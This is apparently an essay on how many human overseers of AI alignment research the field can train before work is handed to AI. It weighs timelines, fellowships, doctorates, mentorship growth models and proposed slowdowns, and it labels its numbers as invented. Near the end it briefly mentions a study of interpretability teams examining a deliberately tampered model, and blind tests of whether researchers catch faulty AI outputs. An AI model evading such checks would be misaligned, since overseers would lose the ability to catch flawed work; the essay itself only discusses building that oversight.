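The philosopher Toby Ord makes the general case in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He cites a forecast by Kokotajlo that can't be summarised by a single year. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top human experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance for dates more than 25 years away. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so he expects a five-year project, such as a book, to keep about 80% of its value. He lists training students in AI safety among the slow projects that people probably underrate.

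With the invented weights, the same reasoning gives a five-year project a 20% chance of finishing in time. Ord's method agrees with the table's, so the difference between 80% and 20% comes entirely from the forecast. Long training is worth taking seriously for anyone who expects hand-off about when Ord expects transformative AI, but not for anyone who believes the November forecasts and doesn't expect a long gap between automated research and trust.

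*Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* uses invented numbers to show how much the possibility of later AI can matter. A short sprint is worth 5 if AI arrives soon and nothing otherwise, while long investment is worth 50 if AI doesn't arrive soon and nothing if it does. With these payoffs, a person should sprint only if she is more than about 91% (50 ÷ 55) confident that AI will arrive soon. The threshold is this high mainly because of the tenfold difference in payoffs. At 80% confidence, long investment wins only if its payoff is more than four times as large.

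One problem with letting the long case decide is that people in it can change their plans. Lawsen made a version of this point in replies to comments on his post. Someone who learns that AI is coming later than she thought can still act on the news, but someone who learns it is coming sooner because it has already arrived can't. He added that it is easier to drop out of a doctorate than to drop into one, which is a reason to let the long case decide.

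We can use the table to estimate how much a trainee loses by waiting. Suppose she spends half a year learning to check specified work, does that work, and starts the five-year training in January 2029 if hand-off still looks distant. If hand-off comes in 2050, she gets 16 years at the higher level instead of 18. That case has a 20% probability, so she loses 0.4 years on average. In the other two cases she keeps the 0.67 or 3 years of simpler work. Waiting therefore protects her against an early hand-off at a small expected loss, provided that she can tell by 2029 which case she is in, which forecasters have so far had trouble doing.

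Commenters on Lawsen's post also objected that his calculation values a year of work equally whenever it happens. One thought an extra year of work now could be worth three to ten times a year of work a decade later, since the field is growing and some research has to happen in sequence. Ten people working for ten years will usually get further than a hundred working for one. Lawsen answered that a doctorate mostly removes a person's most junior years, which are the least valuable, and that people working closer to the arrival of AGI will better understand what they are dealing with. He also thought doctoral students shouldn't be treated as idle, because some produce important research in their second year.

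Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

### The argument that timelines barely matter

John Wentworth goes further than Lawsen in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022), arguing that forecasts should hardly affect what alignment researchers do unless AGI is very close. He says a competent team could build, test and deploy the best current alignment idea in about 18 months at most. If AGI is further away than that, he thinks researchers should improve their understanding and look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred.

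He makes an exception for recruiting and training, where he thinks it matters whether AGI is more or less than about five years away. If it is closer, it might be better to recruit an experienced person who can contribute now than a brilliant young one who needs three to five years of study. If it is further away, he thinks the field should invest heavily in recruitment and mentoring and stop worrying about the date.

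The formula mostly supports Wentworth. If hand-off is 100 years after training starts, five years of training is better than half a year if it makes the trainee at least 1.05 times as valuable per year of work. That threshold rises to 1.18 if hand-off is after 30 years and 1.9 if it is after 10. So whether hand-off is 10 or 30 years away changes the decision only if the longer training makes the trainee between 1.18 and 1.9 times as valuable, and Wentworth presumably thinks the effect is much larger. If hand-off comes within five years, the longer training is never worthwhile, because the trainee would still be studying.

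In 2022 he could say that most forecasters were very confident that AGI wouldn't arrive within 18 months. Today several of them expect automated AI research within about that time, and the invented weights imply an 80% chance of hand-off within three and a half years. By his own threshold, the timeline should now affect decisions about training.

Several people disagreed with him at the time. Daniel Paleka, an AI safety researcher, replied that timelines are closely related to whether the first dangerous models will resemble current ones. Techniques for interpreting transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, might fail completely on other architectures. Wentworth agreed that this matters, but thought people should study which architecture will come first instead of using dates as a substitute. The possibility of a new architecture weakens the 2050 case for a trainee, because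 the table's figure of 18 useful years is only right if what she learns in 2027 still applies in 2049. Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote.

Jacob Cannell, another commenter, thought that if AGI was less than ten years away, scientists had already done most of the key theoretical work, and it would be unwise to start a research career that would produce nothing for five years. If AGI was less than five years away, he suggested becoming an engineer quickly. His argument is about people who want to influence how AGI gets built. It applies less to overseers, because the demand for judgment could peak right before hand-off.

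*Enough about AI timelines*, a forum post from April 2025, argues that a plan is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing if every small change in a forecast would upset it. A training programme that produces nothing until its fifth year is fragile in this sense. It would be much less fragile if trainees could do simple checks after six months and harder ones later.

### What a slowdown would add

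Hand-off dates also depend on what AI developers and governments do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to advance alignment. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models without halting training. The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

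The table below shows how the useful years would change if a slowdown delayed every hand-off date by one or two years. Each cell gives the figures for no delay, a one-year delay and a two-year delay.

| Hand-off date without a slowdown | Half a year of training | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 0.67 → 1.67 → 2.67 | 0 → 0.17 → 1.17 | 0 → 0 → 0 |
| Mid-2030 | 3 → 4 → 5 | 1.5 → 2.5 → 3.5 | 0 → 0 → 0.5 |
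| January 2050 | 22.5 → 23.5 → 24.5 | 21 → 22 → 23 | 18 → 19 → 20 |
| Weighted average | 6.0 → 7.0 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 5.5 → 6.5 | 3.6 → 3.8 → 4.2 |

A two-year delay adds two years to average working time after the shortest training, but 0.6 years after the longest. Trainees in the shortest program are already working when the extra time begins, while those in the five-year program spend most of it studying. Two-year training gains the most in relative terms. In the earliest case, the first ten months of a delay only cover the rest of the training, so a two-year delay gives the trainee 14 months of work.

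A slowdown would also push back the shortfall date. In the earlier example, a one-year delay would remove the shortfall for two-year trainees if they started on time and kept training while the AI companies waited.

The delays proposed or adopted so far are much shorter than a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down enough to handle it safely. It proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. It has also postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues in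 the meantime, that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees into safety and related work, and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model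 slightly underestimates this delay. All of these figures are medians of wide distributions.

In the earliest case, even the five-month figure would increase a half-year trainee's useful time from eight months to thirteen. A two-year trainee would still finish five months too late.

Outsiders can't easily confirm the postponement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger believes the schedule did change, because the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on November 9.

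Lifland thinks the risk can't become very small without many years of slowdown, which he expects to require an agreement with China because the American lead is far too short. A five-year delay would give even a five-year trainee 14 months of useful work in the earliest case. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. It concludes that the United States could slow down on its own more safely than many people think, since Chinese companies would have less new American work to learn from. Roughly, though, a lead of 13 or 14 months could cover Amodei's first extra year but not his second.

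## Whom to hire and how to train them

A slowdown of a year or two would produce more overseers only if senior researchers had already begun to train them. Thousands of people want to learn the work, but the field is short of people to teach them and organisations with room to employ them afterwards.

### How many people are entering the field

Most newcomers arrive through fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations and researchers had published about hiring over the previous three years, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. According to the author's unpublished research, many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which makes them more selective than Ivy League universities. The author had been involved in AI safety for only four months, and warns that most of the other information comes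 from a few prolific people and organisations, especially MATS.

I found no reliable headcount for 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the latest count of technical researchers, the equivalent of 620 full-time staff at 68 active organisations. That is about twice the same author's estimate of 300 for 2022. At 21% a year, the growth rate that best fits the historical data, the number would reach about 750 in 2026. These figures cover technical AI safety, which is broader than alignment research because it includes work such as protecting models against misuse.

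The count is rough. Its author found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. One organisation appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another, but most of the errors probably make the count too low. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 researchers, not the 10 listed, and added that many academics do safety research without calling it that. Another commenter noticed that the author had consistently revised the figures for past years upward, so the figure for 2025 may rise too.

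Even so, fellowships produce roughly three people a year for every researcher in that count, while growth of 21% adds only about 130 researchers. Either the count misses many researchers or most fellows don't soon get a technical research job, and probably both are true. Some people take several fellowships, and others presumably go into policy or back to university. MATS reports that 80% of the people who attended before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. The review's author doubts that fellowships as a whole do much better than that and suspects that short or remote ones do worse.

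If a fellowship lasts three months on average, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will also need 500 to 625 years of mentoring in total. A mentor who supervises three fellows at a time all year provides three years of mentoring, so the programmes need about 170 to 210 such mentors. That is roughly a quarter of the projected 750 researchers, many of whom are junior themselves.

### Why organisations hire so few of them

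In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described a shortage of senior researchers that money alone doesn't fix, because each one can mentor only a few people before the mentoring gets worse. Organisations without spare mentors hire people who need almost no supervision, most of whom are already senior. Junior researchers therefore have trouble getting the jobs in which they would learn to work independently.

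Hiring mistakes are also harmful when nobody has time to correct them, so employers rely on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from somebody they trust. Academic references count for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships help because mentors watch fellows work for months, but several organisations found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

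The same point follows from the verdict formula used earlier for training time. A three-month fellowship usually has room for one project, and a good mentor may make a weak project succeed. If closely supervised fellows succeed 60% of the time whether or not they could have managed alone, a success is no evidence that a fellow can work independently.

Organisations also expect to need different people. MATS Research calls researchers who quickly run experiments on an existing agenda "iterators" and those who create new lines of research "connectors". Technical organisations currently prefer iterators, but most interviewees expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experiments. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years of the interviews, which means between late 2027 and late 2030.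 On these forecasts, someone who starts two years of training in January 2027 and learns mainly technical execution would finish as demand for that skill was falling.

MATS Research, a fellowship provider, drew these impressions from interviews with organisations it chose, and says they don't amount to a quantitative study. A reader asked how well the 2024 edition's predictions had held up, and worried that jobs for connectors might never appear. MATS hadn't checked the predictions, but answered that most organisations used to have one connector, the founder, while everyone else iterated. An organisation whose agents do the iterating could employ several connectors, but nobody has yet shown that organisations will do so.

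### How fast the number of senior researchers can grow

A simple model shows why training time matters so much here. Suppose each senior researcher mentors m trainees for L years, and a fraction f of the trainees become senior researchers. Each mentor then adds fm new senior researchers, so every L years

new number = old number × (1 + fm)

With the invented values m = 3 and f = 0.5, the number of senior researchers multiplies by 2.5 in each training period. That is growth of 58% a year if training takes two years and 20% a year if it takes five. If there are 100 senior researchers in January 2027, two-year training raises the total to 250 by January 2029 and 625 by January 2031. Five-year training raises it to 250 by January 2032.

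The number of senior researchers grows only when a cohort finishes training. On the earliest hand-off date in the earlier table, March 2028, there would still be 100, whether training takes two years or five. By the middle date, mid-2030, there would be 250 if training takes two years and still 100 if it takes five.

More trainees per mentor can't easily make up for slow training. Over ten years, two-year training multiplies the number of senior researchers by 2.5⁵, or about 98. To match that with two rounds of five-year training, each mentor would need about 18 trainees at a time, and half of them would still have to succeed.

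The fraction of trainees who become senior researchers, f, depends on the number each mentor takes, m. A mentor who takes six trainees instead of three gives each of them half as much time. If f falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as a result, she produces 1.2 senior researchers instead of 1.5.

The model also assumes that everyone who becomes senior will mentor. Many would rather do their own research, and AI companies can pay them well to do it. If only half of the new senior researchers mentor, the total after two rounds is about 510 instead of 625. Others leave the field, or an employer hits a hiring limit. In the MATS interviews, some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but were held back by hiring limits.

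A more serious problem for overseers is that the model counts only the number of people. Trainees tend to pick up their mentor's opinions, but an overall safety judgment needs people who reasoned separately. If 100 people train 150 others who share their assumptions, the field can check far more work but may be no better at noticing if those assumptions are wrong.

There are enough applicants for the field to grow. A hundred mentors with three trainees each would provide 300 places, and fellowships alone produce 2,000 candidates a year. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply to comments on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* that growth would also make each senior researcher more useful, because juniors need people to give them direction.

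### Ways to get more overseers

The options differ in how soon they help and what can go wrong. No organisation has compared them directly, so the times below are rough inferences from the training-time estimates discussed earlier.

| Option | How soon it could help | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Convert experienced scientists | Months for checking well-specified work, perhaps one to two years for open-ended work | Their judgment doesn't carry over to alignment |
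| Lengthen fellowships | Six months to a year, for people who are already close | Each fellow uses up more of a mentor's time |
| Hire research managers | Months, if they have managed researchers before | They can't tell when the research is wrong |
| Persuade more researchers to mentor | At once, though their trainees still need years | Their own research slows down |
| Send people to do doctorates | Three to seven years, after a wait of up to a year | They finish after hand-off |

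**Converting experienced scientists** is the only option in the table that might produce a judge of open-ended work before 2029 without relying on an exceptional trainee. A chemist or physicist has already had the slow feedback that a beginner has to wait for. It is unclear how much of the resulting taste transfers, though Wentworth is more hopeful than Nanda. It would make sense to start with people whose old field is close to the work they will judge, such as statisticians for checking evaluations.

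AI companies can more easily find experienced people among their own staff. MATS Research found that they fill jobs implementing safety measures in their products mainly from inside, because their own engineers already know the systems. Outsiders can't learn this work elsewhere. For example, an engineer has to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees into safety and related work, a number equal to about a sixth of the entire 2025 count. They will need time to learn what to look for, and none of the reports on the move says who will teach them.

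Experienced people from outside the field find it harder to enter. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations filling many senior jobs mostly find either juniors who care about the field's goals or experienced people who don't know or share them. Its author thinks new training programmes would still be valuable if they recruit from more senior groups or fill gaps other than junior research.

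**Longer fellowships** would address the complaint that three months reveal too little. In a year with three four-month projects, a fellow would see how her own decisions turned out three times, and the employer would get much better evidence. But a year-long fellowship takes four times as much mentoring as a three-month one, so the same mentors could take only 500 to 625 fellows a year. If the number of applicants stayed the same, acceptance rates of 3% would fall below 1%. Even the best methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, so programmes would reject more people who would have done well. Programmes could keep the short fellowship and offer another nine months only to fellows whose mentors are impressed or still unsure.

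Some organisations asked MATS Research for a four-week trial that would let them screen four or five times as many candidates, accepting that little research would get done. Such a trial would find people who are already good but train almost nobody. An improvement that takes less work would be for mentors to write a standard assessment of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Each assessment would take perhaps an hour and give other employers some of what they would learn by working with the fellow themselves.

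**Research managers** help researchers plan, meet deadlines and resolve problems, so that senior researchers can spend their mentoring time on the research itself. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that they are particularly hard to find, although a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. If a manager let each senior researcher take five trainees instead of three with no drop in quality, the growth factor would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. However, a busy organisation may let the manager judge the research too, which would put her in the position of Wentworth's client, approving work she can't assess.

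**Persuading more researchers to mentor** reduces the research done now in exchange for more overseers later. Some of that loss is avoidable, because a beginner doesn't need a senior researcher for everything. Someone with two years of experience can teach a newcomer to debug an experiment or read a graph, and older students in university laboratories often help younger ones this way. Senior researchers could then focus on judging project ideas, where beginners wait longest to learn from their own work whether they were right.

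### Whether to start a doctorate now

People who work in AI safety disagree about whether anyone should start a doctorate now. Doctorates seem an obvious answer to the shortage, because universities already train researchers and pay many of them to learn.

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) argues for doctoral study on the grounds that alignment lacks research leads, people who can come up with a research agenda and lead it, and that such people often have doctorates. It argues that doctoral students build research taste by working on their own ideas and finding out which ones fail, while junior employees mostly work on somebody else's ideas. Doctoral students also have funding for years, while grants for independent research are short and hard to predict.

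A doctorate also gets around the shortage of mentors. Most professors are not among the field's few senior researchers, so they can supervise doctoral students without taking up those researchers' time. A reader of the post put the acceptance rate at several British centres for doctoral training in AI at about 10%, more than three times the rate at many fellowships. The drawback is that a professor may be an excellent judge of machine learning experiments but not know whether a result matters for alignment. Students have to learn that elsewhere, for instance by visiting a group that works on safety.

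*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, argues the opposite. A PhD takes three to seven years, and its projects last months or years. Students may see their supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not know their topic. Students hear about urgent problems late because the people who discover them work at AI companies. They also lack the computing power for many experiments and can't inspect the most advanced models.

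For an overseer, the lack of access may be the worst of these drawbacks. A student who works only with small models rarely sees a method give disappointing results on a production model, as the best method from Anthropic's agents did. Learning when to expect such results is a large part of judging this kind of research. The lack of access matters less in interpretability, benchmarks and theory, which, according to the post, need relatively little computing power.

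The two posts agree on more than their titles suggest. The critic of doctorates concedes that they build research taste, and thinks a great mentor matters more than the institution. The advocate takes no position on whether someone with a good job offer should do a doctorate instead. Both say students can leave. The critic adds that many who should leave don't, because quitting feels like failure, and recommends deciding in advance when to reconsider. The advocate warns that leaving may upset the supervisor and hurt later applicants from the safety community.

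Timing matters more now than when the advocate wrote. Many American doctoral programs have December application deadlines for the following autumn. Someone who applies in December 2026 would start in about September 2027. A three-year doctorate would then end in September 2030, just after the middle hand-off date, and a six-year one in 2033. Counted purely as training, the doctorate is worthwhile only if hand-off comes much later than the middle date. Lawsen objects to counting it that way because he considers a doctorate closer to an entry-level research job than to school.

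Applying doesn't commit the applicant to starting. An application takes a few days to a few weeks and costs around $80 in fees per university. By September 2027 she will know a good deal more about whether AI is on course to automate research that year, as several forecasters expect, and she can still decline the place. If she doesn't apply, the earliest she can start is September 2028. Applying is therefore worthwhile for a junior researcher without a good job or a long fellowship, even if she thinks she will probably turn the offer down. Somebody who can join a strong team with a good mentor would learn the same skills there with quicker feedback.

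One of Lawsen's critics argued that even if forecasts shouldn't settle any one person's decision, earlier dates for AGI mean that fewer people in the field should do doctorates, so those who do should be a better fit than before. Lawsen replied that he doubts anyone can usefully plan what share of a community should take each path.

### Paying for execution or for judgment

Africa forecasts that senior researchers with good taste will become much more valuable as execution gets easier. He therefore advises the field to stop funding people mainly to implement experiments, and instead to fund researchers with strong judgment and build tools that let them direct many agents. For grants and academic research, he recommends funding open-ended technical work and formalization. He also thinks funders should expect much more from the right mathematicians and theorists, whose problems AI can help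 solve once they are stated well.

Engineering teams told MATS Research that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than juniors do, which is some evidence for the idea behind this advice. A senior engineer notices when an agent has designed something badly and tells it what to change, while a junior often accepts the code and somebody has to rewrite it later. This fits Africa's view, though the evidence concerns software and comes from interviews.

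The obvious objection is that the people who execute research now will later be the ones judging it. If Olah is right that taste needs hands-on experience, a field that stops paying people to execute research also stops training judges. In the growth model, a field without trainees has m = 0, so the number of senior researchers stops growing and funders can only bid for the same few people.

The strength of the objection depends on the hand-off date. Suppose a trainee takes up a tenth of her mentor's time and AI can do everything she does, so her work adds nothing until she finishes training. Three trainees then take up 0.3 of a senior researcher's time, or 0.6 researcher-years over two years of training. The field gains 1.5 senior researchers, who make up the lost time in 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4 years. Training that starts in January 2027 therefore makes up for the lost time by about May 2029, or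 by January 2033 if it takes five years.

If work before 2029 is worth three times as much, as in Levin's example, two-year training breaks even in about March 2030. That is a few months before the middle hand-off date, though trainees' salaries would make the break-even date later. So Africa's advice is right if hand-off comes in 2028, and the objection holds if hand-off comes well after 2030 or if training takes less than two years. For hand-off dates in between, the answer depends on numbers nobody has measured.

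Africa's advice leaves more room for trainees than it first seems to. He opposes paying for execution as an output, but a grant can pay a trainee to run her own experiments because she learns from them, even if an agent would have run them faster. Funders would then evaluate the grant by what she can judge at the end, not by the number of papers. The open-ended technical work he wants to fund gives trainees that experience anyway.

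He is also less certain than his summary suggests, and has low confidence in his recommendation to hire many people with strong taste. He cites Ryan Greenblatt both for the view that lack of taste is alignment's main bottleneck and for the view that the field is short of smart executors. He worries that better ways to check alignment claims, or a sudden jump in AI's general reasoning, could make formalization and taste automatable too. Funders who had invested only in taste would then have been wrong about which skill would stay hard to automate.

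Africa is advising funders, who may be the only ones with a reason to pay for trainees. An organisation that trains a junior researcher loses her mentor's time for years, and a richer company may then hire her. Each organisation saves money by hiring people whom others have trained. It will be more tempted to do so if agents also do the work that used to cover the cost of employing a junior.

There are some early signs of this in the wider labour market. Osmani, in *Earning taste and judgment*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the US had a net loss of about 16,000 payroll jobs a month in 2026, with young people and entry-level roles hit hardest. The University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* says the old arrangement between junior and senior workers is broken and advises young people to look for jobs that involve dealing with others. Neither source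 is about alignment, where the number of trainees depends heavily on a few donors.

In an 80,000 Hours interview in May 2026, Benjamin Todd said he expects many organisations to become top-heavy in the short term, with fewer juniors and more managers who oversee agents. But he also said AI could help less experienced people by supplying experience they lack, so that a nurse, for example, could do work that once needed a doctor. If that happened in alignment, a trainee with good tools could judge work that now takes a senior researcher to judge, and the shortage would ease. The engineers' reports to MATS suggest this isn't happening yet, since the juniors had the same tools and couldn't tell when the output was bad.

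### The criticism that programmes train too many researchers

Some critics think the field's training programmes concentrate too much on research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that they produce few people for operations (running an organisation's finances, hiring and programmes), building the field, or leadership. Fellowships select mainly for research skill, and employers treat a fellowship as evidence that a candidate cares about the field's goals. A good manager who can't do research therefore has trouble getting either the fellowship or the job, except through personal contacts. Organisations that hire generalists often get hundreds of applicants and find almost none of them suitable.

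A shortage of operations staff affects overseers because it limits how many researchers an organisation can employ. A senior head of operations can make it possible to hire several more researchers, and without one, a senior researcher may end up running the office. A shortage of grantmakers limits funding in a similar way. The review cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world award grants for AI safety, and they are so busy that they leave promising projects unfunded. A grantmaker's work is also close to an overseer's, since she judges proposals that she couldn't carry out herself.

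One reply is that researchers can learn to manage, while managers rarely learn enough machine learning to set research priorities. That is a good reason to have a researcher decide what agents investigate, but a weak reason to have one run payroll. The review also qualifies the rest of the criticism. It found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, and it reports that policy fellowships, like research ones, turn away many good applicants.

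### Planning for several timelines

Todd's advice to individuals starts from three scenarios. In the short one, AI companies get an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI may follow by 2030 or even 2028. In the medium one, a shortage of computing power and other bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the long one, the current approach stalls and progress levels off, perhaps for decades.

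He thinks most people shouldn't plan only for the short scenario, even if it is the most dangerous and the most neglected. Someone who has just started college can do little before 2029. After ten years of working her way up in government, she might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much, so it can be worth accepting the risk of being too late. Established people have less to gain from further preparation, and he advises them to focus on the short scenario. Younger people should generally plan for the medium one.

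Todd pictures a person's ability as a rising curve and the value of help as a curve that falls as more people and money arrive, and puts the best year to aim for where they cross. Where they cross depends on the units, so it is more useful to look at ability multiplied by the value of help. This product peaks when the yearly percentage gain in ability drops to the yearly percentage loss in value. Suppose a trainee's ability grows by 50% in her first year, 30% in her second and 15% in her third, while the value of help falls by 20% a year. The product changes by factors of 1.2, 1.04 and 0.92, so she should aim to be at her best after two years. If she expects a 30% loss each year because she thinks hand-off may come soon, the factors are 1.05, 0.91 and 0.81, and she should aim for one year.

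Todd also thinks people can move into AI safety work in about three months. They would take a short course, ask staff at organisations they like how to become employable, apply widely for jobs and fellowships, and produce a piece of work to show. He advises those who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere and then try again. Three months may be enough to find a job, but it isn't enough to become an overseer of anything beyond well-specified work, and Todd doesn't claim that it is.

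He gave this advice in May. His later forecast, based on Anthropic's ratings, makes the short scenario look more likely than it did then. A young person can still plan for the medium scenario without ignoring the short one if she learns to check specified work in her first six months.

The advice creates a problem if everybody follows it. Younger people who plan for the medium scenario need mentors, and the mentors are the established people Todd advises to plan for the short one. A senior researcher who expects hand-off in 2028 has no reason to take on a trainee whose work won't make up for the training time until 2029. If all senior researchers reason this way and hand-off comes in 2032, the field will enter the 2030s with only the senior researchers it has now. A funder could prevent that by paying some of them to teach, starting with those whose own research would suffer least.

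## Whether to do alignment research now or wait for AI researchers

A senior researcher who expects AI to take over her field within a few years has to decide whether to keep doing research or prepare for that change. If AI will soon be able to repeat a year of her research in a few weeks, preparing might help more.

### The case for waiting

The case for waiting depends on developers being able to build an AI that does alignment research safely and so well that people add nothing. If they can, human research matters only until that system arrives, and training newcomers stops being useful even sooner.

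The blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* considers an extreme case where automated researchers make a year of today's progress in a day. They would do 365 years of research in their first year, so two years of human work beforehand would make up about 0.5% of the total (2 ÷ 367).

Experiments already support waiting for AI researchers on measurable problems. In Anthropic's August experiment, agents took only hours on average to beat experienced researchers' best ideas. Someone who plans to spend 2027 looking for a better way to stop models from flattering users may be wasting most of the year.

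People who wait for AI researchers can still prepare. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends that they write detailed proposals for AI to carry out, publish their failed experiments, and build benchmarks for how well AI does safety research. It also suggests that a company use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes running processes that people have already designed, such as a standard safety test, from doing research, which includes coming up with ideas. Its author thought AI could already run many of these processes but was much more doubtful that it could do the research.

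Waiting makes the most sense for projects that are mainly engineering. Suppose that in January 2027 a researcher has a project that would take her six months, and she expects AI agents to be able to do it in one month by July. If she starts in January, she finishes at the end of June. If she waits until July, she finishes a month later but has six months for other work.

The case for waiting is weaker if AI speeds up research less dramatically. Ryan Greenblatt has sketched a future he calls quite optimistic, in which AI makes research three times as fast for a year and then ten times as fast for another, but delays and safety precautions halve the benefit. Those two years would produce about 7.5 years of progress instead of 13. Two years of human work beforehand would be 21% of the total (2 ÷ 9.5), which is too much to skip.

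A vast number of AI researchers may not produce a vast speed-up. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many join the project. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over. AI researchers face the same limit when one experiment has to wait for another, and they have to avoid duplicating each other's work. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, but notes that hardly anyone has measured how many can work usefully at once.

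### What happens to the judges if research stops

The case for waiting is based only on the results of research. Waiting, like following Africa's advice to stop paying for execution, would also stop the field from training judges. If everyone stopped in January 2027 and AI surpassed the existing overseers in January 2029, the field would have lost two years in which a new group could have learned to run projects without supervision.

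This argument holds even if AI later repeats every result in an afternoon, because the trainee keeps the judgment she gained. But it depends on her finishing in time to use that judgment and on developers wanting to hire her. If developers need 500 new overseers and half of all trainees reach the required level, the argument justifies research by about 1,000 trainees, fewer than half of the people who will finish fellowships this year.

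Trainees might not need to do original research at all. They could instead learn to judge research by reviewing AI's work. Olah and Nanda think hands-on experience matters, but they base this on their own careers and students.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning them, to see whether they catch the flaws. Its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar approach might. The closest existing example is a study in which interpretability teams investigated a model that someone had tampered with. Giving the same blind test to trainees who had done research and trainees who had only practised reviewing could help show whether doing research makes people better overseers, which is the field's main reason for continuing human research.

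### Unfinished agendas as directions for AI

The April 2025 forum post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives a reason to continue even research that people have no hope of finishing. Someone will have to tell the first capable AI researchers what to work on. People could point them at a half-developed agenda, but without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment of what matters. The argument concerns theoretical work, such as the study of what agents are and how they should make decisions, which is less likely than interpretability to be useful soon.

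The argument is most convincing for formalization, where people are slow and AI can't yet replace them. One of Africa's examples is defining what it means for one model to align its successor, precisely enough to write the procedure as pseudocode. A researcher who gets halfway leaves work that an agent can continue. She also knows which definitions she rejected and why, which helps her notice if the agent returns to one of them.

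One commenter objected that short timelines still cut the value of long-term research by a factor of about ten, because it takes time away from work on existing models or policy. Even on that estimate, the argument raises the expected value of long-term research. Suppose a theoretical project is worth 1 if AI arrives late and 0.1 if it arrives soon, and there is an 80% chance that it arrives soon. The project is worth 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 on average, compared with 0.2 if an early arrival made it worthless. It is still a poor choice for anyone who could do applied work worth more than 0.28.

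The same commenter worried that a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas, and suspected theorists of looking for reasons to carry on as before. Theorists could reduce the risk of entrenchment by writing down what result would make them abandon an agenda, so that an agent can look for that result early.

Another commenter pointed out that AI companies will decide what their agents investigate, so an agenda that their leaders don't respect may never get any computing power. Someone replied that outsiders can prompt public models themselves, since no company stays ahead for long. But companies might stop selling their best models, or progress might become so fast that even a short lag matters a lot. At the 129-day doubling time that Africa used, the best model can handle tasks 1.6 times as long as a model 90 days behind it can. If progress were five times as fast, the best model could handle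 tasks about 11 times as long. Theorists who want AI to finish their work therefore have to persuade people at the companies, and a former fellow who now directs agents there may be the best person to do it.

### Research that extra people can't speed up

Some research may take years however many people work on it. Alignment researcher Nate Soares (2022) illustrates this in *a note about differential technological development* with a toy model in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces that extra people can't shorten. Even if people work on all the pieces at the same time, the project takes at least 25 years.

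His real-world examples are Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required somebody to withdraw for years and rework the basic concepts. He was arguing against alignment work that also brings AGI closer. In his hypothetical, if AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if researchers complete all 900 years of the other work.

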